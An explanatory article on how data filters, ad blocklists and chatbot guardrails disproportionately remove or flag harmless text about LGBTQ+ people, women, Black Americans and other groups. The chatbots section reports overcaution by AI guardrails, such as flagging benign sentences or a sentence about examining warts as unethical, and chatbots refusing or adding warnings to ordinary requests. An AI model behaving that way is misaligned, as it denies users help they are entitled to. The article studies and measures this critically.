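C4's makers deleted pages that contained words from a list of obscene terms. The list, which includes "sex" and "porn", was originally used to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the collection without this step and got 395 million documents instead of 365 million. The filter had removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with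 about 430 for the remaining ones.

Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents by vocabulary to see what they contained. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. The other 69% included text about medicine, religion, law and infant care, but also some hate speech.

They also searched for 22 kinds of identity term. Terms for sexual orientation were more strongly associated with deletion than terms for race or ethnicity. The paper reports this association as pointwise mutual information (PMI), not as the share of pages deleted for each term. In a hand-checked sample, 22% of the deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample had only 50 documents, so the margins of error exceed ten percentage points.

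These percentages don't show how much of the harmless text about lesbians the list removed from C4. Suppose it deleted 1,000 pages that mention lesbians, 220 of them harmless. That would be 10% of the harmless pages if another 1,980 survived, but half if only 220 did. To measure the loss, an auditor needs to sample the surviving pages as well as the deleted ones.

Dodge and colleagues found that the list removed 42% of documents that software classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. Later counts by Deas and colleagues imply a rate of about 37% for African American Language. Both studies used a dialect classifier that often mislabels lists of rappers' names as African American English, and rap lyrics contain many of the listed words, so the rate for everyday writing by Black Americans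 could be quite different.

### Newer filters

Some developers now block websites instead of words. FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens, excludes adult content with a list of web addresses, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). A hospital's page on sexual health can pass this kind of filter. But if a site for gay men is on the list, the filter removes every page on it, including any on housing or vaccination.

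Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on recent web pages from Common Crawl. They looked up the people named in each page in a database drawn mainly from Wikidata, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people born in formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. Four of the filters show the pattern:

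| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma, an open training dataset | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The filters for obscenity and toxicity removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men. Among the Western women whose mentions they removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, so some of this difference reflects sexual material that the filters were meant to catch. The two quality filters removed far more text and a larger share of mentions of men than of women, but they were poor at removing abuse. The Reddit-based filter discarded 45% of the sentences but kept 69% of those that other filters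 marked as harmful.

Quality filters can remove more pages on some topics than on others, even though they use no topic labels. Lucy and colleagues tested ten quality and language filters on the websites whose "about" pages they had collected. One, modelled on the filter for GPT-3, scores text by its similarity to Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages removed 33% of the pages from home inspectors' sites. Rules devised for DeepMind's Gopher model, which cover features such as length and repetition, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. Many of the fashion pages were product lists.

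Filters meant to keep only English also removed pages from some regions more often than others. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to drop a page from a site associated with Eastern Asia as a page from a site associated with Northern Europe. Some of those pages mixed languages, while others were in English but contained so many local names that the filter misclassified them. Lucy and colleagues didn't examine race or gender, but their results suggest that filters can remove text about a group because of where it appears. If much of the text about ageing women is on skin-care shopping pages, for example, the Gopher rules would probably remove more of it than of text about pensioners' legal rights.

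Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters, and 13 were more likely to remove text classed as African American Language than text classed as White Mainstream English. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test used texts to which the dialect classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8, and in C4 the researchers' own annotators had found features of the dialect in fewer than a third of such texts. Some removals may therefore have been correct, for example where the text was just a list of search terms.

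Image datasets are filtered in a similar way. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) studied a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. The standard filter keeps the 30% of pairs whose captions best match their images, as scored by CLIP. It was more likely to exclude pairs related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men. Some groups that were already scarce in the pool were also excluded at higher rates, which made them scarcer. LAION-400M's makers also filtered with CLIP, so an audit of that dataset describes only the pairs that passed the filter.

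### Advertising

Advertisers that want to avoid upsetting material can give an advertising system a list of words or topics to exclude. The system then keeps their advertisements off matching pages and videos, and publishers may earn less from them. A list that includes "Muslim" or "lesbian" will match a report on a mosque's food bank or a lesbian couple's wedding as readily as a report on an attack. Excluding a whole topic, such as Google's War & Conflict, can be just as indiscriminate.

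The clearest public evidence concerns a different control, the search tool that advertisers use to find YouTube videos and channels. Reporters at the news site The Markup entered terms associated with social justice movements and with their critics. *How We Discovered Google's Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021) reports that Google blocked more than a dozen of these terms, including "Black Lives Matter" and "Black power", but allowed "All lives matter" and "White lives matter".

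Google kept its block on advertisers' searches and extended it to phrases such as "Black excellence" and "civil rights", according to a letter from the campaign group Color of Change, quoted in The Markup's *Citing Markup Investigation, Civil Rights Group Demands Racial Equity Audit at Google* (2021). Google told The Markup (2021) that videos on these topics "can and do monetize", meaning they can carry advertisements. Both accounts can be true, because advertisers can reach a video without searching for its subject. The investigation identified searches that Google blocked but did not measure how much money anyone lost.

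Google also made the test harder to repeat. The Markup's *How We Discovered Google's Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021) explains that newly blocked words began to return the same response as gibberish, so an outsider could no longer tell a blocked term from one with no relevant videos.

This history doesn't show what happens today to advertising beside written news about Black, Muslim or LGBTQ people. Measuring that would require publishers' revenue records. Researchers could compare articles on similar subjects, such as two weddings or two local elections, that mention different groups. Comparing all articles about Muslims with all articles about Christians would mix the effect of the identity term with that of war reporting, which many advertisers avoid regardless of who is involved.

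### Chatbots and writing tools

Many chat products use a second model, called a *guardrail*, to check messages and draft answers. It labels each one safe or unsafe, usually with a category such as sexual content. The product can then refuse the request or withhold the answer.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three freely available guardrails and four training-data filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention gender or regional origin. The table shows how often C4's word list and each guardrail flagged the sentences:

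| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The percentages are high because every sentence in this comparison had already triggered at least one of the four filters. The gaps may therefore not hold across all sentences. For example, if the filters together had flagged 200 of 10,000 sentences about cisgender people and 100 of 10,000 about transgender people, C4's list would have flagged 97 of the first 10,000 and 77 of the second, a lower overall rate for the sentences about transgender people. The results show that, among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the guardrails more often flagged those about transgender people and women,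 but not how often they flag ordinary sentences about either group.

The largest gap in the study is even harder to interpret. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mention Central America, compared with 26.2% for other regions. C4's list flagged 99.3% of the Central America sentences. Rates this high could come from many near-copies of one kind of page, such as sexual advertisements, but the paper doesn't report how many websites supplied the sentences.

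Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that the guardrails had flagged. That figure is not a general error rate for guardrails, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and they asked whether to remove the text from a collection, not whether a chatbot should respond to it. But some of the flags are hard to defend. For example, Qwen3Guard labelled a sentence about how doctors examine warts "controversial" and put it under unethical acts, while the other two guardrails accepted it.

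Small differences in error rates matter more to someone who uses a chatbot every day. If a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of one person's messages and 2% of another's, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 messages is 39% for the first person and 64% for the second. Proebsting and colleagues found that moderation systems flagged acceptable film plots, so a novelist who asks for help with a story could get even more false alarms. A writing tool with a category as broad as Grammarly's "delicate text" could attach warnings to what someone writes about their own religion or sexuality.

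A chatbot may still answer a request that a guardrail has labelled sensitive, because thresholds differ between products, and the main model may refuse a request that the guardrail has passed. Refusals can be tested directly by sending a chatbot pairs of ordinary requests, such as one for a support group for gay fathers and one for a support group for divorced fathers, and comparing how often it refuses or adds a warning. Repeating each request several times would separate a consistent difference from chance variation in the answers.

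### What filtering protects

Some sexual material harms the people it depicts. Díaz and colleagues note that sexual content in web collections has often become public without sex workers' consent. A developer who keeps this content to balance the topics in a training set is using those people's images or words without asking them. Lucy and colleagues add that some writers would prefer to be left out of training data, so removing a page isn't always a loss to its author.

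Filters also remove some demeaning text, as intended. Deas and colleagues' annotators judged that a smaller share of the African American Language texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes after the word list was applied than before, though the share was still about a quarter. The annotators rarely agreed on which texts these were, so the figures are only a rough guide.

A filter can also remove harmless material while leaving in much of what it was meant to remove. Hong and colleagues found large quantities of images from sexually explicit websites in their pool even after a filter for such content had run. The filter had done little to protect the people in those images, and the next step was still more likely to remove captions about LGBTQ+ people.

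Díaz and colleagues warn that filtering could remove nearly half the instances of some identity terms in LAION-400M. Here too, the effect on the group depends on how many of the removed images are sexual and how many are not. If 450 of 1,000 captions with the word "lesbian" were paired with sexual images, a filter that caught 90% of those images and wrongly removed 10% of the others would delete 460 pairs. The sexual share would fall from 45% to 8%, and the number of non-sexual pairs from 550 to 495. On these assumptions, most of the deleted images would be sexual, and the group would lose a tenth of its other depictions. If the filter wrongly removed 40% of the non-sexual images instead, perhaps because it had learned to associate pictures of two women with pornography, only 330 of them would remain.

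### Choosing between the options

Díaz and colleagues list actions for each stage of development, from collecting data to releasing it. The table weighs the main ones from the point of view of the group in the text:

| Action | Possible gain for the group | Possible cost to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Remove text | Fewer sexualised or hateful depictions | Harmless text goes too |
| Add text or rebalance | A wider range of subjects | Synthetic or copied text may bring new stereotypes |
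| Tag text | The model can learn to recognise abuse | Material published without consent stays in |
| Document the skew | Other developers can avoid unsuitable uses | No benefit if they ignore the warning |
| Test the model | Evidence of an actual effect | The skew remains until someone acts on the result |
| Don't use the dataset | No new model learns from it | Useful text is lost, and the replacement may be no better |

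Removal makes most sense when the material itself is harmful, as with sexual images of people who never agreed to their publication, and much less sense for health, religion or discrimination, where the sensitive label mostly marks subjects that people need to discuss. Díaz and colleagues mention filtering specific words such as "frail" from text about old age, but acknowledge that C4 already has little text about older people.

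Tagging suits hateful text better than it suits sexual images. A developer marks the text during training so that the model learns to recognise it, then limits the model's use of it. Deleting all of it can make a model worse at identifying toxicity, according to research by Longpre and others that Stranisci and Hardmeier cite. If that model later moderated a forum, much of the harm would fall on members of the groups that such text attacks.

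Adding text is usually the least harmful way to address an association like the one between "elderly" and illness. It keeps pages about dementia in the training data and adds examples of older people who work or travel. Díaz and colleagues suggest collecting or generating new text, then training versions of the model with and without it to see what changes. This is expensive for a large model, whereas testing an existing model for the association costs far less and shows whether there is a problem to fix.

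It would help if developers read a few hundred removed and a few hundred surviving texts for each group, whichever filter they choose, and published the share of harmless text it removed. Stranisci and colleagues similarly recommend that anyone who releases a filter's word list document how often it flags text about different groups.

### What the law requires

Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and related datasets, and found that recent ones tended to describe data filtering vaguely. They found no mention of filtering training data for harmful content in the reports for several models, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3.

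The EU AI Act requires more disclosure, though mostly to regulators. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they selected and curated their training data, including how they filtered it, and any methods they used to detect bias. The Act doesn't limit how much text about a group they can remove or require them to report removals by group. A provider could therefore meet the requirement by describing its word list accurately, without counting how many pages about lesbians the list had deleted.
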